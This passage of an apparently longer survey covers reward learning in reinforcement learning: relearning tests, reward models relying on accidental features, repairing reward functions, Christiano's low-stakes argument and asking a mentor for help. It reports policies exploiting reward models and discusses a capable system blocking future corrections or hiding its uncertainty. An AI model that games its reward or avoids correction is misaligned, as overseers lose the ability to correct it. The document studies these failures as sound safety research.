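The middle two rows are identical, so keeping the uncertainty helps only if the robot can act on it, by asking or being cautious. The last robot's mistake may be the hardest to notice, because it never brings back a pear for anyone to comment on.

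### The relearning test

A policy can do well even when the reward model it trained with could not train a new policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) with a relearning test. They trained a policy and a reward model together, froze the reward model, used it to train a new, randomly initialized policy, and scored that policy by the true reward.

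Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In each run, a program used the true reward to answer 2,000 comparisons, spread over 50 batches. The researchers varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of training, they trained ten reward models, then trained five new policies on each model.

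Longer training improved the original policies but made the new ones worse. A developer who looked only at the original policies would have picked the reward models that were worst for training new policies.

McKinney and colleagues think the cause is the mix of clips the program compared. With 8 million steps, the original policy trained for 160,000 steps between batches, and the comparisons were mostly between clips of good running. With 1 million steps, it trained for only 20,000 between batches, and the clips covered bad, middling and good running more evenly. A new policy starts out flailing, so it needs a reward model that can distinguish slightly better flailing from slightly worse. The original policy could probably rely on earlier versions of the reward model for this, when its own clips were also bad. Asking only about a policy's recent behaviour, as QPA does, could concentrate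 the data in a similar way.

This explanation is a hypothesis, since the researchers didn't test it by, for example, adding clips of bad running to the 8-million-step data. They also found no such effect in a small grid world. Longer training there eventually moved the learned reward further from the true one by a standard distance measure, but the new policies did no worse. The researchers suggest that in such a simple world the original policy either finds the best behaviour or fails to explore at all, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

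Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had already run a similar test on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward models, and it did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In those three games, its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score fell sharply, because it had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly.

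If a policy exploits the reward model during joint training, the behaviour soon appears in the clips being rated and gets bad ratings. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance with joint training, but persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. This looks like a different problem from the reward model giving a new policy poor guidance, and McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two failures have the same cause.

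Relearning can also succeed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports tests on two simulated walking robots. With ordinary reward models, new policies ranged from worse to better than the originals, depending on the amount of feedback. With reward models that also encoded how actions change the environment, new policies did about as well as, and sometimes better than, policies trained on the true reward. So the way a developer trains the reward model seems to matter, not just which comparisons go into it.

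### High scores where nobody compared anything

McKinney and colleagues traced one kind of failure in detail. Their task used a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so few comparisons included the outside room. The reward model, a neural network, still gave every outside square a score, and some of these scores were higher than any score in the inside room.

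When the reward model was a single network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When it was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same either way, so the benefit of averaging appeared only in the relearning test.

Averaging works here because the networks' accidental high scores fall in different places. Suppose the best inside square scores 10, and each of 200 outside squares gets an independent random score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The chance that at least one outside square scores above 10 is about 71%. Averaging five independent networks cuts the standard deviation to 1.8, which lowers that chance to about two in a million. Real networks' errors are correlated between neighbouring squares and between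 networks trained on the same comparisons, so averaging helps less, and it doesn't help at all if all five networks learn the same wrong rule.

### Rewards that rely on accidental features

Networks can easily learn the same wrong rule if two rules fit the data equally well. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that feeds a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the paper's recordings, the spoon stayed in front of the patient's face, so moving it forward also moved it closer to the mouth, and the reward model learned to reward moving forward. Training a policy on this reward model encouraged the robot to push the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

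The researchers fitted reward models for three tasks to over 52,000 simulated comparisons each. They then trained new policies on these reward models and, separately, on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

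Poor training of the policies does not explain these results. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward had a return of 277 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward had a return of only 124 under it, so training had successfully optimized the learned reward.

The high accuracy is misleading because the unseen comparisons came from the same kind of recordings as the training comparisons. More of them would not have distinguished the two rules, but a few comparisons with the spoon behind the patient's head could have. In the reaching task, removing the arm's joint angles and speeds from the reward model's inputs greatly improved the new policies. These inputs had nothing to do with the true reward.

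Reward models can learn to rely on accidental features even when they are trained directly on the true reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on a grid world where an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block. An agent standing on the block hides it, and the reward model learned to give a high score whenever no block was visible. When the researchers deleted the block from the picture, the model gave a score close to 1 even though the agent had not reached the goal.

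The researchers then put two goal blocks in the world. The reward model now gave about 0 for reaching a block and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. These numbers were wrong, but reaching a block still scored highest, and new policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. They also imagined an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. A policy trained on this reward model would head for that object and earn no true reward.

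In the Atari game *Seaquest*, Michaud and colleagues found that their reward model relied mostly on the score display. Hiding the display made the model's output much noisier, and the return of policies trained on it fell from 712 to 540. But the return of policies trained on the true reward fell further, from 1,746 to 934, so the drop may have had little to do with the reward model. Inspecting a reward model can therefore show that it relies on an accidental feature, but doesn't establish whether a new policy will perform worse as a result.

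### When the same action has a different result

The results of actions can also change. Suppose a robot that turns left is equally likely to end up on carpet or in a puddle, and the data show only that turning left is worth 5 on average. Rewards of 10 for the carpet and 0 for the puddle fit the data, but so does the reverse. If the floor changes so that a left turn always ends in the puddle, the learned reward for turning left could be 0, 10 or anything else.

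*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this. If the data reveal only the average reward of each action, and the effects of actions change in enough states, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained in the new environment. Comparisons between recordings that show where the robot ended up could distinguish the carpet from the puddle, but even these provide no information about places the robot couldn't reach when people made the comparisons.

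Even data that determine the reward in principle may not be enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which a reward learned from the behaviour of experts who are only approximately optimal performs very poorly once the effects of actions change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies one response, which is to collect demonstrations in several well-chosen environments.

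### Reward models for other people's language models

Many developers of language models download a published reward model instead of training their own. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested how well this works by using 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results if they came from the same model family as the language model being trained and had learned from prompts similar to those used to train it. When either the family or the prompts differed, results dropped significantly, and some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly helped.

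The reward models' mistakes mattered much less in best-of-N sampling. The researchers had one language model write 16 responses to each prompt and used each of 113 reward models to pick the best one. The reward models' benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. Best-of-N sampling does not train the language model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

A reward model can also make training a new language model very slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens when the scores vary too little among the responses the language model is likely to give. Suppose a reward model gives one excellent response a score of 1 and every other response a score of 0. If a language model gives the excellent response 10% of the time, the push from the earlier policy gradient formula is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If it gives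 that response one time in a million, the push is about 90,000 times weaker, and training barely starts.

Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be much better than another for training some starting models and much worse for others. When they trained several small language models with four published reward models, the best reward model varied by language model and was not always the most accurate one.

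*RewardBench 2* recommends copying the training recipe for a good reward model instead of using the finished model. A developer could reuse the comparisons to train a new reward model, starting from their own language model. That should help with the mismatch between model families, but not if the comparisons cover the wrong prompts.

### Repairing a reward function

If a reward function works in most situations, correcting its worst mistakes may take fewer answers than learning a new one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward function that a person wrote. In one of their tasks, a system controls self-driving cars that are joining a highway. The true goal is short journeys for everyone, but the written reward is the average speed of all vehicles. A policy trained on this reward makes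 the cars block the on-ramp, which keeps traffic already on the highway moving fast.

Their method learns a correction and adds it to the written reward:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers, and ask which run in each pair is better.
3. Fit the correction to all the answers so far.
4. Add the correction to the written reward and return to step 1.

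Many corrections to the written reward fit the same answers, and the choice among them can determine what the next policy does. Suppose the written reward gives 10 for blocking the ramp, 8 for smooth merging and 6 for ordinary driving, but smooth merging is actually best. People have said only that ordinary driving is better than blocking. Raising ordinary driving to 11 would fit that answer, but the next policy would then choose ordinary driving over smooth merging. If blocking were lowered to 5 instead, the reward would also fit the answer, and the next policy would choose smooth merging.

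The method therefore penalises changes to the preferred run's score in each pair that the written reward ranked wrongly, and any change to the scores in pairs it ranked correctly. Both penalties fade over the rounds, in case the written reward's main problem isn't overrating bad behaviour. Concentrating on overrated behaviour fits the earlier regret bound, in which regret comes from overestimates away from the best policy.

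The researchers tested the method on the traffic task, setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, and a small grid world, using simulated answers instead of human ones. The method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch.

Because of the results from McKinney and colleagues, the researchers also trained new policies on the repaired rewards. These policies were close to optimal in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. The researchers then trained these policies for longer than they had trained policies during the repair. Performance held up in the traffic task, improved in the pandemic task and eventually got worse in the insulin task.

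Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't explain why the insulin task went wrong, but the way the repair works suggests a reason. The repair corrects only errors that show up in the policies it compares, and those policies had all trained for a limited number of steps. With more training, a policy can find overrated behaviour that no comparison included. The researchers prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes error-free answers and a policy that is optimal under the repaired reward. The insulin policy evidently wasn't optimal yet. They advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair, so the repaired reward may not be safe to use with a stronger optimiser.

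The researchers did not run the same retraining test on rewards learned from scratch, so the results don't show whether repaired rewards work better than learned ones when reused. The written reward may also account for much of the success, since it gives sensible scores in many situations that nobody compared. When the researchers started from a random neural network instead of the written reward, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance in the grid world. All the new policies trained in the same environments as before, so the tests don't cover changes like the removal of the wall.

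### Does a reward need to survive reuse?

One reply to these failures is that a reward model needs to work only once. McKinney and colleagues accept that a developer who just wants a passable policy for the training environment can keep the policy and discard the reward model. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make the more general point that several reward functions may fit the same data, which is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the developer's intended use.

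The reply is right about a single, fixed use, such as the food robot's while the wall stands. Keeping the old policy can also be safer than retraining. If the robot keeps following the apple route after the wall comes down, it still collects 8, though it misses a pear worth 20. Retraining on the arbitrary score could leave it with 0.

But developers can easily leave the original use without noticing. In the insulin task, more training was enough to do this, even though the environment and the training algorithm stayed the same. The reply also doesn't help people who download published reward models, which are meant for reuse. McKinney and colleagues add that a method whose reward model works only for the original policy is really a way of learning policies, and that developers may well want to train a more capable policy later without collecting all the feedback again.

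A developer can share the questions and answers along with the reward model to show which scores are based on human answers. For the food robot, that record would contain one question about the apple and none about the pear.

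## Whether errors can be corrected after the policy has moved

A wrong score for the pear does limited harm if someone can still correct the food robot. When the arbitrary score makes the robot fetch a worthless pear instead of an apple, each trip loses 8. If the person complains after ten trips and the developer lowers the score, the total loss is 80, and the robot fetches apples from then on. A developer who can count on such corrections doesn't need a reward model that is accurate in every future situation.

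Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, turned this idea into an argument about when new situations are dangerous. He explained it in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP.

### The low-stakes argument

The argument has three premises:

1. **No single decision matters much.** People care only about the system's average behaviour, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new feedback and retrain.
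2. **Good feedback continues.** People keep judging the decisions that the system makes, and their judgments capture what they want well enough.
3. **The model adapts.** Retraining on the new judgments improves the system's behaviour in the new situations.

If all three hold, the system may behave badly for a while after its situation changes, but the total loss while it adapts stays small, even if nobody anticipated the change.

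Christiano's formal version compares the system with an aligned one, meaning one that does what people want. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is

total loss ≤ constant × ρ × k × √T

This is a regret bound for online learning, in which the system acts while it learns. The total loss can keep growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. The table sets the constant to 1 and T to 10,000.

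| Most that one decision can cost (ρ) | Decisions before retraining (k) | Limit on total loss | Limit per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The cost of a decision includes all its later consequences. Christiano defines Uₜ(y) as the expected value of making decision y at step t and behaving perfectly afterwards. The value of behaving perfectly from step 2 onwards is then the same as the value of whatever the system did at step 1, so these terms cancel when added up:

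total loss = Σ (Uₜ(best decision) − Uₜ(actual decision))

An action that ruins everything afterwards therefore counts as one very expensive decision.

Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex losses, but the losses of neural networks aren't convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold in practice, at least relative to the best model that training can find. Such a bound wouldn't limit errors shared by every model in the family. For example, the earlier reward model that could not represent a preference for medium-length answers would keep making mistakes however often developers retrained it.

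### A hundred small mistakes or one large one

Suppose a system makes 100 bad decisions before retraining corrects it, and each causes a loss of 1. Over 10,000 decisions, the average loss is 0.01. If the system instead makes only one bad decision, but that decision causes a loss of 10,000, the average loss is 1. Retraining can then prevent another such mistake, but it doesn't recover the loss.

Rare disasters are also hard to learn about from experience. Suppose an action usually gains 1 but has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000. Its average value is about −9, yet a system has a 61% chance of taking it 500 times without a disaster, and all 500 judgments would then be favourable.

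*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem of irreversible errors with an agent that has to choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0. The agent can't reverse its choice, so nothing it learns later helps. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that guesses loses an average of 5,000 in reward.

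Some definitions of regret would miss this loss because they compare the agent with the best policy only in the states the agent reaches. Once the agent is stuck with a reward of 0, every action is equally good, so the agent counts as optimal. Christiano's definition does include the loss. The choice can reduce the total reward by 10,000, so ρ is 10,000 and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

When one failure ends everything, a system can be safe over a long period only if its total risk shrinks, not just its average risk. Instead of aiming for a low average loss, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. With a 0.1% risk per decision, the chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without a catastrophe is about one in 22,000.

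Christiano offers low stakes as a simplifying assumption that he does not expect always to hold. He told Filan that deployed systems will almost certainly be able to fail so quickly that guarantees about average behaviour are too weak. His example is a system that works well except that, once in a quadrillion decisions, it decides to start killing people. Assuming low stakes lets him study how to find a good objective separately from how to prevent sudden catastrophes. He also likes that the assumption is about the world the system acts in, because assuming that some part of the algorithm works well could hide most of the difficulty in that part.

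The objection that some decisions are irreversible doesn't refute his argument, but it limits where a developer can use it. The argument probably applies to a film recommender most of the time, but it doesn't apply to a surgical robot.

### Late, slow or mistaken feedback

Some harms take a long time to appear. Christiano's example is an assistant that writes emails. Its user can rate an email before it goes out, after a friend has replied, or three years later, by how the friendship turned out. A user who rates early may not know which email will work best. Waiting provides more evidence, but it also gives the assistant more room to manipulate that evidence.

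Waiting also makes k much larger. At 20 emails a day, a three-year delay is about 22,000 emails. With that delay and the constant set to 1, the bound on the average loss stays above ρ, the largest loss one email can cause, until the assistant has sent about 480 million emails. In practice, a developer would combine early and late ratings, but the early ones can't correct a harm that nobody has noticed yet.

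The situation may also change faster than people can label it. Suppose the system makes 100 mistakes after each change before retraining catches up. If changes come every 10,000 decisions, 1% of decisions are wrong. If they come every 200, half are wrong, and if they come every 50, retraining never catches up. Standard regret bounds compare the learner with one fixed model, so they guarantee little if no single model is right throughout.

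Feedback can be prompt and still be wrong. Christiano points out that it would be very hard for a person to tell which of two infrastructure bills is better. Retraining on mistaken judgments makes the system better at producing outputs that people wrongly think are good. The low-stakes assumption does not prevent this. Even if safeguards made every big change slow, a society could still get steadily worse through thousands of small changes that nobody understood.

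One proposed remedy is to help people judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggests training assistants on easier tasks first. Someone judging a novel written by an AI system, for example, could use one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check the grammar. The paper leaves open whether the assistants' mistakes would add up.

### Behaviour that avoids correction

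Underrated behaviour tends to escape correction, including when developers refit the reward model during training. If a pear is worth 20 but the robot scores it at 5, the robot keeps fetching apples worth 8. It loses 12 on every trip, but nobody sees the mistake because the robot doesn't fetch pears.

Christiano's formal version assumes that the system sometimes acts at random. If the robot picks one of its three routes at random on 3% of trips, it will take the pear route about once in 100 trips. By then it will have lost about 1,200, but the person can finally correct the score. This works only where the robot can safely try anything, and near a ravine a random turn could destroy it. Exploration can therefore make up for missing feedback only if the first premise, that no single decision matters much, holds.

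A more capable system might avoid correction deliberately. If it plans ahead using its current reward model, a plan that blocks future corrections can score well, because a correction would change what it pursues. The low-stakes assumption rules this out by requiring that no system can quickly corrupt its training process or seize resources from people. A developer relying on the argument would have to show that the assumption holds for their system, and good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence that it does.

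### Accuracy in states the system has never visited

Leike and colleagues want a reward model to be accurate even in states the system has never visited, so that the system can recognise good behaviour it hasn't tried and avoid bad behaviour without trying it. These two aims relate, respectively, to the underestimates and overestimates in the earlier regret bound.

Feedback on what a system did comes too late to prevent the first disaster. A cooking robot shouldn't have to serve a poisonous meal to learn that people object. Leike and colleagues suggest several ways to teach a system about such outcomes in advance:

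- **Hypothetical events.** A model of the environment could generate scenes for people to judge. But such a model may work poorly in states the system hasn't visited, so the scenes might leave out important details or make no sense. Describing the events in words may be easier.
- **Planning with the reward model.** A system that predicts the results of its actions can score those results before acting, and can ask about them. This helps only if it predicts the right results. A robot whose map leaves out the ravine will not ask about falling into it.
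- **Blocked actions.** A penalty can be outweighed. If falling into the ravine has a score of −100 but the robot wrongly expects food worth 500 at the bottom, it will still drive in. A rule that blocks the action doesn't depend on the other scores, but people have to know which actions to block.

The best reply to Leike and colleagues' demand is that nobody knows how to meet it in general, as they acknowledge. They note that common neural networks extrapolate linearly far beyond their training data. If a reward model learned from meals of up to 500 grams that each extra 100 grams adds 1 to the score, it could give a 50-kilogram meal a score of 500, and more data on ordinary meals wouldn't fix this.

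The demand is also stronger than safe behaviour requires, because dangerous states only need scores low enough that the policy avoids them, as with the cliff edge. Even this requires either someone to think of the danger or a pessimistic method that gives all unfamiliar states low scores, which would miss some pears worth 20. Asking in advance also takes effort, and how much depends on how many possible futures the questions have to cover.

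Even so, Leike and colleagues are right that later feedback can't replace advance knowledge when a harm is irreversible. A few questions about such harms may be more useful than many about the current task.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How much a system has to know in advance also depends on its purpose. Christiano's *ambitious vs narrow value learning* describes a range. At one end, a narrow value learner learns the goals someone is pursuing now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. At the other, an ambitious value learner learns what the person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died tomorrow. Learning rewards only where they affect current decisions is closer to the narrow end.

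The ambitious version of value learning needs answers that people don't have. People are often inconsistent even about simple matters, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and the system would also have to judge technologies that nobody has imagined. The strongest reason to attempt it anyway is that a very capable system will eventually make long-term plans that no human would think of, and knowing someone's short-term goals isn't enough to tell whether they would want the results.

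*What is ambitious value learning?* defines the aim as learning an explicit function that captures what humans care about, so that a system maximising it could do better for people than they could themselves. The essay assumes unlimited computing power and data, so researchers could even place people in simulated worlds with false memories and watch what they do. Because the data can include any situation, this assumption removes distribution shift. A reader objected that the false memories might change people's values, which are what the experiment was meant to measure. The author replied that researchers could start from the person as they are now and keep their real memories, but the later values might still depend on which experiences came first.

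Christiano defends the narrow approach by arguing that some current goals remain useful in unfamiliar situations. People want to stay in control of their AI systems, gain resources and understand the world better. A system that learned these goals well could make long-term plans while leaving people able to decide what to do with the results. It could also keep asking questions as circumstances changed.

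This defence relies on continued correction, so it shares some premises with the low-stakes argument. It also requires the system to understand "remaining in control" correctly from the start, because a system with the wrong idea of it may remove the means by which people would correct that idea. Christiano recognises that the system would need a robust understanding of meaningful control. A developer who learns values selectively should therefore treat questions about control as relevant to almost every decision, even if the current task never raises them.

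### Recognising unfamiliar situations

A system could also learn about new situations as they arise, by asking before it acts. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that no reward function learned in advance will be right everywhere. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. If a vase is now in the way, the robot's training data don't show whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. Developers could add vases to the training data, but they can't add everything, and the world keeps changing. Plaut concludes that a system should detect unfamiliar situations, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives.

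The strongest reply is that a system can draw on more than its training for one task. Leike and colleagues suggest that systems which have learned broad concepts, such as fairness and cooperation, may need much less feedback to learn what a user wants. A robot built on a language model could probably infer that people don't want their vases broken. Such inferences would settle many similar cases, but not those where people's wishes differ or general knowledge is misleading.

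Theory gives Plaut's proposal some support. In the 2024 work on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues let an agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. They first proved that asking is not enough in general. In the worst case, any algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. Asking less and less often becomes safe when the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and advice carries over between similar situations:

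extra risk from using advice given in another situation ≤ L × (distance between the situations)

If L is 0.01 and the nearest situation the agent has asked about is 2 units away, following the mentor's advice from that situation adds at most 2 percentage points to the risk. The agent can therefore ask the mentor when it is far from every situation it has asked about, and otherwise mostly act alone. Both the total extra risk and the rate of asking then approach zero over time.

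The 2025 work by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward. They compare the agent with the mentor from the same starting point, so an irreversible mistake counts in full. The average loss again approaches zero, but it can do so very slowly. If describing a situation takes n numbers, their bound on the total loss grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Halving the average loss can then take 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, where n is how many numbers it takes to describe the situation. That is 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about 4 million times as many when n is 10. The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic.

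Experiments show how hard detection can be. In the video game *CoinRun*, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and succeeded about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. Plaut reports that he and his collaborators compared methods for deciding when such an agent should hand control to a mentor. Several sophisticated detectors did no better than a random choice, made at the start of each level, of whether to ask the mentor for help.

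Two simple rules worked best. One was to ask when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and the other was to ask with a fixed probability at every step. The second rule works because the agent is more likely to ask the longer it spends on a level, and an agent that has spent a long time on a level has probably missed the coin. But the rule also depends on running to the wall being harmless in *CoinRun*. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the agent might reach it before asking.

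Results with language models were more encouraging. Researchers gave 12 models 144 tasks that required tools, with a short instruction to quit if they couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information. With this instruction and no special detector, average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Another language model gave the scores. The option to quit may not explain the whole gain, because the researchers did not test a prompt that simply told the models to be careful.

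Asking also has practical limits, because one person can supervise only so many systems and may respond too slowly. Plaut argues that people should not deploy systems in high-stakes settings without some supervision, though he expects commercial pressure to make some companies do so anyway. He also accepts that a misaligned system might hide its uncertainty. He proposes training systems to be uncertain about their objective, so that asking helps them pursue it, but he does not offer this as a way to catch systems that are already deceptive.

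For cases where nobody can help, he and a collaborator studied an agent that can either follow its trained policy or switch to a safe fallback with a reward of 0. The agent first tries its policy only in situations close to its training, then gradually in less familiar ones. They proved that its average loss approaches zero if situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and rewards don't drop suddenly as situations become less familiar. A cliff edge violates the last condition because the reward falls from −1 to −100 in one step.

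The fallback also has to be safe. A coffee robot can usually stop and wait, but a car that stops in the fast lane may cause a crash. Choosing a fallback therefore requires knowing in advance something about what people value in situations the system won't recognise.

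## Learning for a range of future decisions

Developers can't ask about every situation a system might face, but many can guess which changes are likely. Someone who installs a food-gathering robot may know, for example, that the wall in front of the pear is old and might fall. The developer can aim for accuracy in a limited range of future decisions. This takes more answers than accuracy for the current decision alone, but far fewer than accuracy everywhere.

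### What an answer is worth before the decision arrives

The expected value of information extends to later decisions by averaging over them. If P(d) is the probability that the system will face decision d before it can ask again, then

value of question q today = Σ P(d) × (value of q for decision d)

If a decision may come up many times, the expected number of times replaces the probability.

In the earlier example, the robot knows that the apple is worth 8, while the pear is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20. Knowing the pear's value raises the expected return by 4 if the wall has fallen, but makes no difference while the wall stands. If the wall has probability p of falling before the robot can ask another question, then asking about the pear today is worth 4p, or 0.4 when p = 10%.

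Asking early has no advantage over waiting if the robot can still ask after the wall falls and the question lowers the return by the same amount then. Suppose each question lowers the return by 0.3. Asking now gains 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 on average. Waiting gains 0.1 × (4 − 0.3) = 0.37 on average, because the robot asks only if it needs the answer. With p = 10%, asking early is better only if a later question would lower the return by more than ten times as much as an early one.

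Asking early therefore makes most sense when a later answer would come too late, as with irreversible decisions. It also makes sense when people respond slowly. If the person is away for the first 30 trips after the wall falls and the robot gets no other feedback, an answer today is worth 30 × 0.4 = 12.

The developer has to supply the probabilities. If the true chance that the wall falls is 50% but the developer puts it at 1%, asking about the pear appears to be worth 0.04 when it is worth 2. If the developer never thinks of the wall falling, its probability in the calculation is zero, and the question appears to be worth nothing.

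### How the range of decisions limits the acceptable errors

A wider range of decisions leaves less room for error. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much less for models of an environment's dynamics, which predict where actions lead. A planner typically uses such a model to compute averages of the form

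average of [reward now + γ × v(next state)]

Here v is a function that estimates the future reward from each state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of such functions if, in every state, they give the same averages for every combination of policy and function. The system can then use either model to plan with those policies and functions and get the same result.

Suppose an action leads to carpet 20% of the time, to a wooden floor 50% of the time and to a puddle 30% of the time. If v is 5 for carpet and wood and 0 for the puddle, its average is 3.5. Any model that gives the puddle a 30% chance gets this average right, however it divides the remaining 70%. Now suppose the model must also get the average right for a second function, which is 5 for carpet, 1 for wood and 0 for the puddle. That average is 1.5, and a model can get both averages right only if it gives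 all three outcomes their true probabilities.

Grimm and colleagues proved that this happens in general. With S states, A actions, m sufficiently different policies and k sufficiently different functions, the number of values in the model that can still vary freely is at most

S × (S × A − m × k)

With 10 states and 4 actions, an unconstrained model has 360 free values. If the model must be adequate for four policies and five functions, at most 200 values remain free. With ten functions instead of five, none do, so only the exact model is adequate.

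A developer can benefit from stopping before that point. Grimm and colleagues experimented with models too small to describe their environments fully. They found that training for value equivalence led to better policies than training for accurate predictions, especially when the models were very restricted.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues later found, in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), that planning well doesn't require the exact model. The model only has to be right about each policy's own long-run value. Many models can meet this requirement even when it covers every policy, and planning with any of them leads to an optimal policy. These models can ignore irrelevant details, such as the background of an image. But if the requirement leaves out even one policy, the guarantee can fail, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

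This research mostly takes the reward function as given. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers on training dynamics models for the decisions they support, and defines the basic problem as one where the reward function is known. A developer trying to learn human values does not know the reward function, but may already have a good simulator.

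The shrinking carries over to rewards. Suppose a reward model has to get the differences in return between the food robot's routes right:

| Routes the reward model must serve | What it can still get wrong |
|---|---|
| Cherry and apple, cherry and corn | The cherry, the pear, and the shared level of the apple and corn |
| Also cherry and pear | The cherry, and the shared level of the other three |
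| Also apple and corn, without the cherry | The shared level of all four foods |
| Also the apple alone | Nothing |

Choosing the best route requires less than this, because a bad route's score only has to be low enough that the route isn't chosen. The table still shows what widens the range of decisions for a reward model. New routes become available when the environment changes, so the developer has to consider future environments. Two reward models that give the same scores to every listed route can give scores that differ by any amount outside the chosen range.

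A developer who doubts that the list is complete can also keep some general accuracy. Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *DT2*, do this for digital twins, which are simulations of real systems such as a patient's body. Their training loss is

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × ranking error

The ranking error is high when the simulation puts policies in the wrong order, but it gives little weight to pairs of policies that are almost equally good. On a set of control tasks, using this error in training reduced regret by more than 50% while increasing squared prediction error by 17%. The rankings also improved for policies not used in training. However, the method needs target rankings, which Amad and van der Schaar estimate from past data using a known reward. For human values, those rankings would have to come from people.

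### Training for a range of rewards

Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, developed a method for medical decisions where goals may change. One hospital may want to shrink a tumour as much as possible, while a palliative-care team may care more about side effects. The disease behaves the same way in both places, so they want to reuse one simple model of it. Their method, robust decision-focused learning, writes the reward as a weighted mixture of known goals. It chooses the model that makes

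average over later goals of (true return of the policy planned with the model)

as large as possible, while keeping the return under the current goal above a set minimum.

They illustrate the problem with an agent that moves in two directions. A step covers 1.5 units in one direction and 5 in the other, but the model can store only one number for both. The current reward depends only on the first direction, so ordinary decision-focused learning settles near 1.5. If the reward later includes the second direction, which has a cliff at 13, the agent underestimates its steps in that direction and goes over the edge. Fitting the data as accurately as possible gives 3.25, which is wrong for both directions. The robust method searches for the number that works best across the range of rewards.

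The researchers then used a simulator of brain tumours treated with the drug temozolomide. At each step, the policy either gives the drug or doesn't. The reward combines tumour shrinkage with a penalty for drug concentration. They trained with a weight of 0.75 on shrinkage and wanted the model to work for weights from 0.5 to 1. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, the robust model's policies reduced tumour diameter by about 35%, compared with 20% for ordinary decision-focused learning. For patients who could tolerate more, both methods reduced it by about 50%.

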